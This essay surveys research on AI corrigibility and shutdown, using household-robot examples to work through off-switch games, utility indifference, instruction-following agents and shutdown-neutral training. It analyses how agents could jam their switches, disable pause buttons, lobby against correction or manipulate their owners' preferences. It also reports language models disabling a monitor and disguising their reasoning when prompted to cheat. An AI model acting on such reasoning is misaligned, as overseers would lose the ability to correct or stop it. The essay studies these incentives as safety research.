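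So a measure of power doesn't need beliefs about what this owner wants, but all of these measures need a decision about which outcomes count as different, and treating them all alike is also a way of weighting them. A defender could fairly reply that a list of possible states doesn't describe what people value, but a robot that used such a list would work as hard on the gravel as on the breakfast if both added equally to the count. Both papers suggest drawing the list from the generic human goals that language models have learned, which would bring in beliefs about what people in general want. Heitzig and Potham also suggest replacing the plain sum with one weighted by the AI's changing estimate of people's goals. That would move the design away from pure empowerment and towards an assistant that tries to learn what its owner wants.

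### The three test situations

When the owner orders coffee, a robot that maximises Harms's first term fetches it, provided Q gives some weight to wanting coffee. The robot that Heitzig and Potham describe also obeys in the end, because a person whose orders had no effect could reach fewer goals, but it may check first. In one example, a person gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. Asking her to confirm once raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96, while asking twice lowers it slightly.

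During the hour she is asleep, both robots prepare for what she might want later. Harms observed that in his simplest model, everything the agent does before an order is preparation. Q determines which wishes his robot prepares for, and the list of goals determines which wishes the other robot prepares for. If a goal gave no weight to drinks, the robot would have no reason to fill the kettle unless hot water was useful for something else.

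These choices can affect what a robot would do about the humming box. Harms noted that his formula has no separate term for warning the principal about something she failed to foresee. His robot has a reason to mention the pump only if Q gives enough weight to value systems that want both quiet and a dry cellar. The other robot would probably ask her to confirm, since a flood would reduce what she can do afterwards. But it counts the power of everyone affected, with extra weight for those who have the least, so it might refuse if the water would also ruin a poor neighbour's home. Harms's Cora would warn her principal and then obey.

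The same concern for people's power can lead this robot to resist its owner's control. Heitzig and Potham expect it to let people pause it in many cases but usually to prevent them from destroying it, because destruction would permanently end its help. In one of their simulations, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. If there is a real chance that she would destroy the robot if she could, it leaves the pause button working only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven. Otherwise it disables both the pause button and the destroy button.

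## Taking direction from the principal's preferences

Heitzig and Potham's robot counts how many goals its owner could reach and avoids guessing which ones she has. It may therefore disable her controls without considering whether she would mind. In three other proposals, the robot's goal is to do what she wants or what she asks. She wants and asks for many things, so it has plenty to do. It also has a reason to accept correction, because she wants it to or because it can learn what she wants from her corrections.

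### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a person and a robot. The robot's goal is to maximise the person's utility, but it is unsure what she values, and she can't write her values down correctly. The robot has a plan and moves first. It can carry out the plan without giving her a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling its off switch; it can switch itself off; or it can tell her the plan and wait for her to either switch it off or let it go ahead.

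Suppose the household robot is thinking of throwing out a box of old letters in the attic, and that doing so would be worth +10 to the owner if she is tired of the letters and −20 if she treasures them. The robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she is tired of them. Throwing them out without asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she always decides correctly, the letters are thrown out only when that is good for her, so asking her first is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the robot does that.

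Asking helps only because her decision depends on what the plan is worth to her. If she tossed a coin, the plan would go ahead half the time whether or not it was good. Waiting would then be worth −1 (half of −2), and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point by contrasting a person who presses the switch with a bolt of lightning that turns the robot off, from which the robot learns nothing about its plan.

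Waiting still beats the alternatives even if the owner makes the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time. She then allows a good plan with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, so the expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2.

| What the robot believes | Act without asking | Switch itself off | Ask an owner who is always right | Ask an owner who is wrong 20% of the time |
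|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance that the plan is good | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Certain that the plan is good | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

The second row shows what happens if the robot becomes certain that she is tired of the letters. Acting is worth 10, and asking is worth only 8, because she would wrongly stop it one time in five. The robot therefore throws the letters out without asking. With this owner, it would do the same whenever it put the chance that the plan is good above eight ninths. It asks if it puts that chance between one third and eight ninths, and switches itself off if the chance is lower.

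Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if it thinks its plan could be either good or bad for her. A robot that is certain of its plan's value has a reason to defer only if she is perfectly rational. They argue, for example, that a car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch. Most people would agree about the toddler, but the robot would apply the same reasoning to any adult whose judgement it trusted less than its own.

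The emptiness objection doesn't apply to this robot. The owner's utility ranks throwing out the letters, watering the plants and making the coffee, so the robot has a reason to do one rather than another. But it accepts correction as a means of finding out what is good for her, not as a terminal goal, and it stops deferring when it thinks it already knows.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that knew its owner's values perfectly might still lack a fact that she has, which could also keep it deferring to her. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, therefore calls an agent settled only if it thinks human intervention would correct neither its goal nor its mistakes in pursuing that goal. Clark argues that a settled agent that cares about people's welfare has no reason to wipe them out but has a reason to make them less likely to intervene. Such a robot could keep its owner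 healthy and comfortable while keeping her uninterested in using the off switch.

### Wanting the switch to work

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, considers an agent's acceptance of correction fragile if it is only a means to an end. If the agent's idea of the overseer's values differs slightly from what she would conclude on reflection, the two become adversaries. He applies this criticism to the approach behind the off-switch game, in which a machine infers a person's values from what she does.

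Christiano proposes an "act-based agent," which serves the overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference that it be corrigible. When she presses the off button, it turns off because she wants it to. It doesn't have to learn anything from the press, and the designers don't have to balance its incentives.

The difference matters when the robot is certain that the owner is tired of her letters. She would probably dislike the robot going behind her back, even if she came to agree about the letters. If her dislike lowers the value of acting by more than 2 points, acting is worth less than 8 and the robot does better to ask. But if the plan were worth 100, asking the owner who errs 20 per cent of the time would be worth 80, so her dislike would have to lower the value of acting by more than 20. A robot that simply added her preferences together could therefore override her whenever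 the plan was worth enough.

Christiano discusses a version of the agent that instead predicts how happy the overseer would be with each action. If the robot planned to clear the attic at night because she would stop it during the day, it could easily predict that she would object. He argues that judging whether a plan misleads someone is easier than inventing the plan, and that a machine can predict that people want off buttons to work without having a very accurate model of them. He also expects these predictions to improve as machines become more capable.

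Christiano thinks that small errors in such an agent would tend to shrink. A robot with a slightly wrong idea of its owner's preferences still knows that she would like the idea to be more accurate, so it helps her correct it. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam. Harms later made a similar argument for pure corrigibility. Christiano accepts, though, that a machine can fail to learn corrigibility properly, and that learned corrigibility doesn't protect against this failure.

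In this design, all of the agent's guidance comes from the principal's preferences, including the guidance to be corrigible. If a robot's owner finds its questions tiresome and wants it to get on with the task, the robot has less reason to ask. Christiano claims only that such an agent will be robustly corrigible if we want it to be.

### Saying, meaning and wanting

An agent that tries to satisfy someone's preferences has to work out what they are. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), the researcher Seth Herd proposes a narrower goal. His agent learns what its principal tends to mean by what she says, and does what she means. He doesn't want it to have a separate goal of being helpful, because it would then have to decide for itself what counts as help.

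Herd compares the agent to a good employee. The first time his boss asks him to prepare a report, the employee confirms what should go in it and when it will be ready. If she tells him to increase sales of one model, he doesn't do it by taking customers from another, since she might not want that. Even if he is sure she really wants a holiday, he doesn't clear her diary for a month without asking. Herd calls this approach "do what I mean and check".

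What the owner says, what she means and what she would want on reflection can call for different actions:

| What the owner says | Taken literally | What she probably means | What she might want on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Get me a coffee" | Any coffee, including yesterday's | A fresh cup, made the way she likes it | To sleep better and not need coffee |
| "I need some rest" | A remark that asks for nothing | An offer to take over some of today's jobs | A month's holiday |
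| "Bring me my cigarettes" | The packet, even if it is empty | A cigarette now | To give up smoking, or to stop trying to |

Herd's agent works from the third column. Harms's agent also stops short of the fourth, which is why it didn't buy Alice ice cream. The coffee example comes from a commenter on Herd's later essay, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), who imagines an AI with so much initiative that it responds to an order for coffee by reorganising the person's life until she no longer wants any. Another commenter gives the example of a smoker who keeps failing to quit. Her mistake could be smoking, if she doesn't really want to smoke, or trying to quit, if she does. Her behaviour fits both interpretations, so an agent meant to serve her real preferences has to decide which of them are real.

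One commenter objects that the third column leads back to the fourth. To know what the owner means by every order, the robot would have to understand all her values. An agent that understood them perfectly and acted on them might as well have them as its own goals. Herd agrees that perfect instruction-following would require this understanding, but thinks an imperfect version tolerates more error. The owner can explain herself in as much detail as she wants, and the robot can ask questions. This reply is convincing for orders about coffee and reports, but less so for an order such as "do the right thing", which another commenter raises. Herd answers that his agent would then come close to one with good values of its own, and that the question is how it would understand "the right thing".

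An instruction-following agent also needs a rule about which instructions count. The robot's training might reward it for carrying out the latest instruction. Herd points out that it would then have the familiar incentive to resist shutdown or new orders, since either could stop the coffee from arriving. One remedy is to make the robot care most about following its principal's next instruction, but it can't do that while switched off, so it would still resist shutdown.

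Herd therefore suggests a ranked list of standing instructions. The robot's first priority is to shut down when told to, its second is to stay open to new instructions, and its third is to carry out the latest one. He admits this feels like a clumsy hack. It also makes the robot impurely corrigible, because the first two items cover correction and the third is a base goal that the owner can change at any time. Herd thinks Harms's pure corrigibility is probably a better target, but he doubts developers will adopt it, since they already train their models to follow instructions.

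### When the principal is silent

The owner's silence affects the three agents differently. The robot in the off-switch game has nobody to ask, so it compares throwing out her letters with switching itself off. If there is a 60 per cent chance that she is tired of the letters, it leaves them alone. At 70 per cent, throwing them out would be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, so it would do that unless it could wait until she was available. The act-based agent can still be guided by the owner's preferences, which she has even while asleep.

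The instruction-following agent has any instructions the principal gave earlier. Herd also wants it to care about the ones she will give later, so it should not spend the whole budget on one plan or turn off its phone to avoid interruptions. Caring about future instructions gives it a reason to stay ready while she is silent. It may also give it a reason to extract orders from her, and Herd says its standing instructions might have to forbid coercing her.

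A permanent silence is harder to deal with. Herd doesn't have a good answer to who should take over if the principal dies or disappears, though his ranked list includes shutting down if she is missing. Her preferences might guide the robot for somewhat longer than her orders would. But in a comment on the essay *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, Herd says that people have few long-term intentions, and he limits his proposal to short-term ones. If the owner never formed a view about what should happen to her house in fifty years, the robot can't discover one by studying her more closely.

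### When the principal asks the AI what to want

The owner might also speak up, but only to ask the robot for guidance. Suppose she is having the kitchen painted and says she will want whichever colour the robot recommends. The robot's goal is to give her what she wants, but she will want blue if it recommends blue and green if it recommends green. The two recommendations tie because she gets the colour she wants either way. This is circular deference, in which the robot relies on her preferences to decide what to do, but those preferences depend on what it recommends.

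The emptiness objection then applies to this one decision, even though the goal ranks the robot's other options. The robot can still pick a colour, but something other than her preferences will determine the result. Suppose there is blue paint in the cellar, and a 10 per cent chance that the shop has run out of green. Recommending blue is certain to satisfy her, while recommending green has a 90 per cent chance. So the robot recommends blue, and she comes to prefer it because it was easier to supply.

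Deferring to her preferences is circular only to the extent that the robot's answer creates the preference it is supposed to satisfy. Most requests for advice are not circular. If she asks which paint lasts longest, the correct answer doesn't depend on what she comes to believe. If she asks which colour would suit her taste, the robot can consult the taste she already has.

A comment on Herd's 2024 essay raises a related worry. People may ask an AI which politician to elect, or whether a plan for controlling a superintelligent AI will work. Nobody can check the answer quickly, so the AI can tell them what they want to hear, and may even believe it. Telling the AI to be truthful doesn't solve this if people aren't strongly motivated to hear unwelcome truths. The AI then repeats their own opinion to them with apparent authority.

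### When the AI shapes what the principal wants

In the off-switch game, the owner's values are fixed before the robot moves, but real people change their minds, sometimes because of what somebody tells them. Suppose the robot can persuade the owner to be glad to lose her letters, even if she treasures them now. Persuading her and then acting is worth 10 if the robot scores the plan by what she will want afterwards, compared with 6 for asking an owner who always decides correctly. The same plan is worth −2 if the robot scores it by what she wants now, because she will agree even when she shouldn't.

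The principal's current preferences give the better answer here, but a robot that always followed those preferences would ignore her when she changed her mind for good reasons. An act-based agent can check whether she would now approve of being persuaded this way, which rules out an obvious trick. The check is less reliable against a long series of remarks that each seem harmless to her at the time but together leave her with preferences she would once have rejected.

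Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI with brain-like motives safe, worries about this kind of gradual change. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he argues that people's goals are too undetermined and too easy to influence for there to be a sharp line between advice and manipulation. He considers an AI that wants people to feel good and also wants to respect their preferences and social norms. He fears that the first desire would eventually prevail because the AI would slowly change the norms until people welcomed a future of drugged bliss.

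Byrnes begins by observing that if Bob lies to a man about what a button does and the man presses it, we ordinarily attribute the press to Bob's will rather than the man's. Byrnes thinks this treats a person's will as something that causes other things but has no cause itself. In fact, all our wants have causes, including hunger, upbringing and earlier conversations. He adds that we tend to call an influence advice if we like it and manipulation if we don't.

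He expects this to matter more as AI gets better at predicting people. An AI that could foresee how each possible remark would change its owner's wants would struggle to tell which ones left her will alone, because every remark would have some effect. Its desire not to manipulate her would then do little to restrain its other desires. People who are good at influencing others usually think of what they do as inspiration or leadership, not manipulation.

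Byrnes considers several ways to draw the line without the idea of an uncaused will, and finds a problem with each:

- The AI could avoid changing what people want, compared with what they would want if it did nothing. But even true information can change what people want.
- It could move people towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection. But there may be no single conclusion, and Byrnes doesn't know how to train an AI to have this goal.
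- It could give people information without caring what they end up wanting. But he thinks its most important job will be to explain surprising truths, and it can't explain them well if it doesn't care whether people understand. What they understand then affects what they want.
- It could leave people to judge which influences are good. But the AI could gradually change their judgement too.

### Replies to Byrnes

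Harms, whose withdrawn formula used the first of these methods, replied that the formula should protect only a person's terminal values. An AI may tell the owner that a shop is closed, which changes her plan to go there but not what she cares about. It should not tell her harrowing stories about pigs to make her care more about them. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection, but he still didn't know how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

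Another reply is that the AI would try to make sure people fully understood its evidence and arguments, but would not try to influence their conclusions. A household robot could follow this rule fairly easily by explaining the case for a new boiler until the owner could repeat it, then stopping, even if she still preferred the old one. The robot could still influence her by choosing which subjects to explain, because an hour spent on boilers leaves less time for anything else.

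The researcher Abram Demski suggests asking which changes of mind people trust in advance. Many people don't want to try heroin, even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't consider that a legitimate way to acquire a preference. Demski would have an AI avoid changing people in ways they consider illegitimate. He expects an account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values, so his proposal helps describe the problem but doesn't make it much simpler.

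One commenter describes an idea from the Alignment Research Center that deals with self-confirming preferences more directly. The AI imagines the different people its principal could become, depending on what it does, and acts only if they would approve on the whole. Suppose a very persuasive advertisement would make her want a world full of paperclips. The version of her who saw it would approve, but most of the others wouldn't have seen it and would be horrified, so the AI doesn't show it to her. This would also protect the letters, if most of the robot's other possible actions left the owner still treasuring them. It wouldn't settle the colour of the kitchen, because the versions who heard "blue" would outvote the others only if the designers gave them more weight.

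Other commenters think imperfect answers may be good enough. Some cases are clear, they say, and people can agree to therapy or coaching meant to change them. One reply is that some clients later decide their therapist manipulated them. An owner could also order her AI to warn her about anything it does that she might consider manipulative. A critic imagines an AI with a slight preference for a future full of pink ponies. It could arrange matters so that she never asked the relevant question, or so that the honest answer sounded harmless. A defender replies that an AI that really wants to obey would use all its intelligence to look for manipulation, and would not want to get around her order.

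This last disagreement depends mainly on whether the AI has any other aim. Byrnes thinks it will need one, because in his view people who solve hard problems care directly about the results. But the painted kitchen example suggests that even an agent with no other aim may have a reason to influence what its owner wants. If its goal is for her to have what she wants, it is more likely to succeed when she wants something easy to provide. An agent that only follows instructions has less reason to influence her wants in general, although it may prefer easy instructions.

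Byrnes's argument therefore counts most against agents that try to satisfy people's preferences over many years, because they can change those preferences a great deal in that time. It counts less against a robot learning how its owner takes her coffee. Byrnes limits his conclusion to the brain-like AI he studies and makes no claim about language models.

### The three test situations

If the owner orders coffee, all three agents have a reason to fetch it. The robot from the off-switch game takes her order as evidence that coffee would be good for her. The act-based robot fetches it because she wants it, and the instruction-following robot because she asked for it. If she changes her mind while the robot is on its way, the off-switch robot stops because her new order is new evidence, and the act-based robot stops because her preference has changed. The instruction-following robot stops if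 its designers have ranked new instructions above its current task. If they trained it only to complete that task, it has a reason to ignore her new order.

During the hour she is asleep, the first two robots might tidy the kitchen, because she would probably like that. They would be more careful with her letters, which she couldn't replace. The act-based robot would also let her sleep, since she would rather be rested than hear about a trivial fault. The instruction-following robot would finish any jobs she had left it and stay ready for new ones. It wouldn't tidy the kitchen unless she had asked it to.

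The robot from the off-switch game has a reason to warn her that the humming box is a pump before unplugging it, because she will make a better decision once she knows. If she still insists, the robot has to judge whether she cares more about quiet than about a dry cellar or is making a mistake. If it is sure she is making a mistake, it leaves the pump running, just as the car ignores the toddler. The act-based robot also warns her, because she would want to know, but if she insists, it unplugs the pump because she wants the decision to be hers.

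The instruction-following robot checks with her if it suspects she meant only "stop the noise". But if it is certain that she meant exactly what she said and doesn't know about the water, it has nothing to check, and her order alone gives it no reason to mention the flood. Herd suggests having the agent predict the likely results of major requests before carrying them out. With a standing instruction to report those results, the robot would warn her and then do as she decided, but she or its designers would first have to think to give it that instruction.

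## Adding a task to the shutdown rule

An instruction-following robot has little to do until somebody instructs it, and a robot that cares only about obeying its off switch has little reason to do anything useful. An obvious remedy is to give the robot a job. The fifth requirement of 2015 already assumes one, called the base goal. Researchers who work on this version of the problem expect the job, not corrigibility, to give the robot its reasons to act. The difficulty is stopping the job from also giving the robot reasons to interfere with its switch.

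### Two scores and a button

Soares and colleagues start with two utility functions. One scores what the agent achieves if nobody presses the shutdown button, and the other scores how well it shuts down if somebody does. The most direct way to combine them is to use the first when the button is unpressed and the second when it is pressed.

Suppose the household robot gets one point for each of ten clean rooms if nobody presses the button. If its owner presses it, the rooms no longer count, and the robot gets a fixed payoff for switching off and less for staying on. If the robot leaves the button alone, there is a 40 per cent chance that she will press it. The robot can also jam the button so that nobody can press it, or bang saucepans to raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent. Jamming and banging each take as long as cleaning one room.

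The robot expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × the payoff if it leaves the switch alone, 9 if it jams the switch, and 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × the payoff if it bangs saucepans.

| Payoff for switching off after a press | Leave the switch alone | Jam it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 14 | 9 | 18.9 |

Once the owner has pressed the button, the robot switches off in every row, because staying on scores less. The size of the payoff affects only what the robot does before the press. If the payoff is too low, the robot jams the switch, and if it is too high, the robot gets itself switched off. Soares and colleagues prove that each failure occurs whenever the robot can take such actions and the payoff is far enough from the right value.

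In this example, the robot leaves the switch alone if the payoff is between 7.5 and 10.2. The range shrinks as the robot gives up less cleaning to interfere. If jamming and provoking each lose it only a tenth of a room, the range is 9.75 to 10.02. The right payoff also changes during the day. Suppose the payoff is 10 and the robot finds a better mop that would let it clean fourteen rooms. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 10 = 12.4, but jamming it is worth 13, so the robot jams it.

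*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows the same thing in a simulated car factory. The agent gets 2 points for each petrol car it builds and 1 for each electric car. After some years of deliberation, the people in the simulation press a button that changes the score for petrol cars to −2. The agent then switches to electric cars, as it should, but before the press it diverts some production into lobbying for a delay. When Holtman varies the reward for electric cars built after the press, the agent lobbies for a later press if the reward is below 2 and an earlier one if it is above 2. It stops lobbying only when the reward is exactly 2.

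### Compensating the agent for a press

The programmers don't have to guess the right payoff, because the agent can calculate it. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would try to take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong suggests making the AI indifferent to the detonation.

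Soares and colleagues turn this into a compensating term. Write N for the normal score, S for the shutdown score and a for the agent's first action. After a press, the agent receives S plus

f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

where E means the expected value. The first part gives the agent everything it could have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second part takes away whatever it expects to get for shutting down.

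Suppose the payoff for switching off is 5. If the robot leaves the switch alone, N is 10 and f is 10 − 5 = 5, so it gets 10 if nobody presses and 5 + 5 = 10 if somebody does. Jamming and provoking are each worth only 9, because the robot finishes one room fewer, so it leaves the switch alone. It would do so even if interfering took only a second. After a press it still shuts down, because switching off gives it the higher S and the compensation f, which depends only on its first action, can no longer change.

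Soares and colleagues prove that, until the agent learns whether the button has been pressed, it behaves exactly like an agent that pursues N and believes the button will never be pressed. It therefore works effectively toward N but has no reason to prepare for being shut down.

Suppose the robot is building a lawnmower. Fitting a receiver, so that the mower stops when the owner presses the button, would take cleaning time worth 0.1 points. Without the receiver, the mower would keep going after a press, and S would be −1,000. The compensation for leaving the receiver out is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the robot gets −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 after a press. With the receiver it gets only 9.9, so it leaves the receiver out, however much S penalises a runaway mower. For the same reason, it would not spend a minute mending a frayed wire in its own switch.

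The other failure comes from the words "not pressed" in the formula. In an example from the 2015 paper, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5 points. But it can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the coin must have landed heads if the button hasn't been pressed, so the expected normal score without a press is now 10. The compensation makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, as though pressing the button after bad news could prevent the bad news. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that somebody would press the button.

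Carey and Everitt describe a later variant, causal indifference, that fixes some of these problems. The agent evaluates its plans as if something outside its influence decided whether the button was pressed. The agent then gains nothing by pressing it after tails, and has to prepare for both cases. If the designers weight the cases equally, the mower with a receiver scores 0.5 × 9.9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.45, and the mower without one scores −495. The agent still has no reason to tell its owner anything that would help her decide when to press.

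Holtman claims to have built a safety layer that meets all five 2015 requirements, including the one about helper systems, and proves that it works in a large class of simulated worlds. The proofs don't cover hostile worlds, where something may be strong enough to break the layer. Holtman also reports that he later found an agent that provably meets all the requirements but is still less corrigible than people would like.

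### Can fixed scores make an agent accept every correction?

A small example suggests that the designers can't find one fixed set of scores that would make the robot welcome every correction.

The robot will serve coffee, tea or cocoa at noon, and its utility function gives each drink a score. The owner is about to correct the robot, after which it will have to serve whichever drink she names. The robot can accept the correction, or it can disable its receiver and serve whichever drink it chooses.

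Suppose she is going to name tea. The robot strictly prefers to accept only if tea scores higher than every drink it could serve after disabling the receiver. One of those drinks is tea itself, so the robot is at best indifferent, and only if no drink scores higher than tea. For it to be indifferent whichever drink she names, coffee, tea and cocoa must all have the same score. The robot then accepts every correction but has no reason to make one drink rather than another, as expected from the emptiness objection.

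The designers could let the score depend on whether she corrected the robot. If coffee, tea and cocoa score 3, 2 and 1, and a correction adds 3 points, the worst drink with a correction scores 4 and the best drink without one scores 3, so the robot accepts every correction. But on a day when she would have left it alone, the robot has a reason to provoke a correction, perhaps by pretending to be confused.

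This argument applies when each final outcome has a fixed score. Utility indifference avoids it because the compensation depends on what the agent could otherwise have achieved in its situation. Two more recent designs also avoid it. One rewards an agent for a prediction about each action, and the other doesn't assume that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

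*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a procedure that turns an existing goal into a corrigible version of it. The procedure works for almost any goal, provided the goal isn't itself about which goals the agent has. Correction here includes changes to the agent's goal as well as shutdown, but only through channels the designers have chosen, which excludes tampering by outsiders.

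The procedure has four steps:

1. The designers let the agent refuse any correction at no cost. Each action now has two versions, one in which the agent accepts corrections and one in which it refuses them.
2. They make the agent care only about the reward for its present action. That reward is a prediction of how much the action would earn over time under the original goal.
3. The prediction always assumes that the agent will refuse corrections, even when it chooses to accept them.
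4. The agent gets a small fixed bonus for accepting.

Giving a robot the power to refuse seems perverse, but it makes every other way of avoiding correction a waste of time. Suppose again that the owner may press the button at noon, when the robot has cleaned five rooms, and that those rooms count. With a bonus of 0.5, the robot's options score as follows:

| What the robot does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
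|---|---|---|
| Cleans and refuses to switch off | 10 | 10 |
| Cleans and accepts | 8 | 10.5 |
| Jams the switch first and would refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Jams the switch first and would accept | 9 | 9.5 |

The second step isn't enough by itself, because a short-sighted robot rewarded for its ordinary predictions would still rank jamming above accepting, by 9 to 8, though no longer for the sake of its future. The third step removes this difference by giving the robot credit for all ten rooms even if it lets the owner stop it after five. The bonus then determines whether the robot accepts or refuses. The bonus gives the robot no reason to seek corrections, because it is the same for every accepting action.

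The design also works in the case of the coin and the arm. The prediction assumes that the robot would ignore a press by the arm, so a tail is still worth nothing and the robot gains nothing by building the arm.

### What the transformation achieves

Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible in the sense that the agent's best actions would be the same if its goal were guaranteed to survive every correction from the chosen channels. Hudson also proves that, until the first correction arrives, the agent achieves the original goal as well as an agent that pursues it directly. This second result assumes that the same action has the same consequences whichever goal the agent has. If people cooperate more readily with corrigible machines, as Hudson expects, the corrigible agent may even do better.

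The agent also lets people interrupt it partway through an action. It receives its reward when it selects an action, before carrying it out, so it can't increase that reward by tampering with its own goal.

The proofs depend on jamming the switch having some downside for the robot, because the transformed goal doesn't discourage interference that has none. The basic version also gives the robot no reason to put a receiver in the lawnmower. Hudson's extension addresses this by letting the agent refuse corrections to its helpers too and adding a penalty for building helpers that can't be corrected. The penalty has to exceed anything the agent could gain by building one, and somebody has to list the actions that count as building one. Hudson doesn't fully define these actions, but suggests that training a neural network on an incorrigible goal might serve as an approximation for now.

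In the first experiment, an agent in a grid had to reach a target by crossing two tiles, each of which sent a shutdown signal 90 per cent of the time. Only one tile was an approved channel. The agent could press buttons to disable the tiles, and was meant to disable only the unapproved one and accept shutdown from the other. When both tiles were active, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of 64 training runs, close to the maximum of 90 per cent. Agents trained in four other ways accepted it in less than 10 per cent. Agents that couldn't refuse a signal from the approved tile often disabled that tile instead, as Hudson's account of the incentives predicts.

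The second experiment rewarded agents for picking fruit, ripe or unripe. Picking certain unripe fruit usually triggered a correction that would make the agent avoid unripe fruit in future. Ordinary agents nearly always refused the correction. When fruit was plentiful, a large reward for accepting corrections worked about as well as the transformation, but it worked less well when fruit was scarce. Some agents given this reward ignored ripe fruit beside them to look for a correction.

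Hudson also gave three language models programming problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating. In the prompt, Hudson told them to cheat and said that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it caught them. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. With a prompt that described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to almost zero.

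This last result is weaker evidence than it appears. The transformed prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so a model that followed instructions would leave the monitor on whatever its incentives. The drop in disguised reasoning is more interesting, since the models weren't directly told to avoid it, but most of the disguised reasoning had come from a single model, Kimi-K2.5. Training a model on the transformed goal would be a better test, which Hudson leaves to future work.

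### Comparing only courses of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from the agent's preferences. Besides the theorem about tampering with the button, *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) proves two more. One suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether somebody presses the button. The other suggests that an agent that cares enough about the future to be useful will make sacrifices now to influence whether somebody presses the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. A patient robot might skip a morning's cleaning to prevent somebody from pressing its switch next week.

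A designer therefore wants the robot to lack a preference between being switched off and staying on, without losing the preferences that make it do its task. Thornley distinguishes two ways of lacking a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two options will prefer either of them as soon as it improves slightly, but someone with a preferential gap won't. For example, a traveller who can't rank a week in the mountains against a week by the sea may still be unable to when the seaside hotel adds a free breakfast. Utility indifference needs constant recalculation because any improvement to one option creates a preference for it, whereas a preferential gap can survive such changes.

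In Thornley's later proposal, as Thorstad states it, the agent prefers one possible course of events to another only if both have the same length. The robot may prefer a course that ends at five o'clock with a clean house to one that ends at five o'clock with a dirty house, but it has no preference between either of these and a course that ends at noon.

Such a robot can still care how it makes coffee. Suppose it will run for either one hour or three, and the owner enjoys its coffee this much in each case:

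| What the robot does | It runs for one hour | It runs for three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Makes filter coffee | 4 | 12 |
| Makes instant coffee | 2 | 6 |
| Blocks the switch, then makes filter coffee | 3 | 11 |

The robot makes filter coffee because it is better than instant in both columns. It also leaves the switch alone. Blocking the switch would make the second column more likely, but the robot doesn't prefer that column to the first, and within each column, blocking only wastes time the robot could have spent on coffee.

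Other choices are less clear-cut. A slow cold brew might be worth 0 after one hour and 15 after three. Thorstad describes a measure, used in training, that takes the agent's result at each length as a percentage of the best possible result at that length, then averages the percentages, weighted by how likely each length is. Filter coffee gets 100 per cent at one hour and 80 per cent at three, while cold brew gets 0 and 100 per cent. If the two lengths are equally likely and the robot can't affect that, filter coffee scores 90 per cent and cold brew 50. If three hours is 90 per cent likely, filter coffee scores 82 per cent and cold brew 90. The robot's choice of what to make therefore still depends on its beliefs about when it will stop.

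### Training and its price

Thorstad describes an attempt by Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues to train agents of this kind. The agents collect coins on a small grid and can step on a button that makes the game last longer. The training reward encourages them to collect as many coins as possible given the game's length, and to make each length equally likely. With two lengths, an agent that chose each half the time would score 1 bit on the researchers' measure of neutrality, and one that chose the longer game 90 per cent of the time would score about 0.47. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and coin collection.

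By this measure, an agent can be perfectly useful without collecting as many coins as it could. In Thorstad's example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button because that lets it collect two coins. The trained agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, and counts as perfectly useful because it collects as many coins as it can in whichever game it chooses. If the long game offered a thousand coins, it would still choose the short one half the time.

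Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you will either go to prison or you won't, and you are better off with the money either way, so you shouldn't pay. The argument fails because paying affects whether you go to prison. The trained agent similarly ignores how its actions affect how long it runs.

The loss of performance could be serious for a household robot. Suppose the robot's battery is low and it can clean one room now or charge itself and clean nine. A robot whose goal is clean rooms charges itself. A neutral robot charges itself half the time and cleans five rooms on average. The owner can plug it in, but a robot working far from people couldn't rely on that. Thorstad argues that longer lives are often worth choosing because an agent can do more good in them, and calls the lost performance a "safety tax". He finds only weak evidence that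 agents will resist shutdown in a catastrophe, so he doubts that designers should accept this loss.

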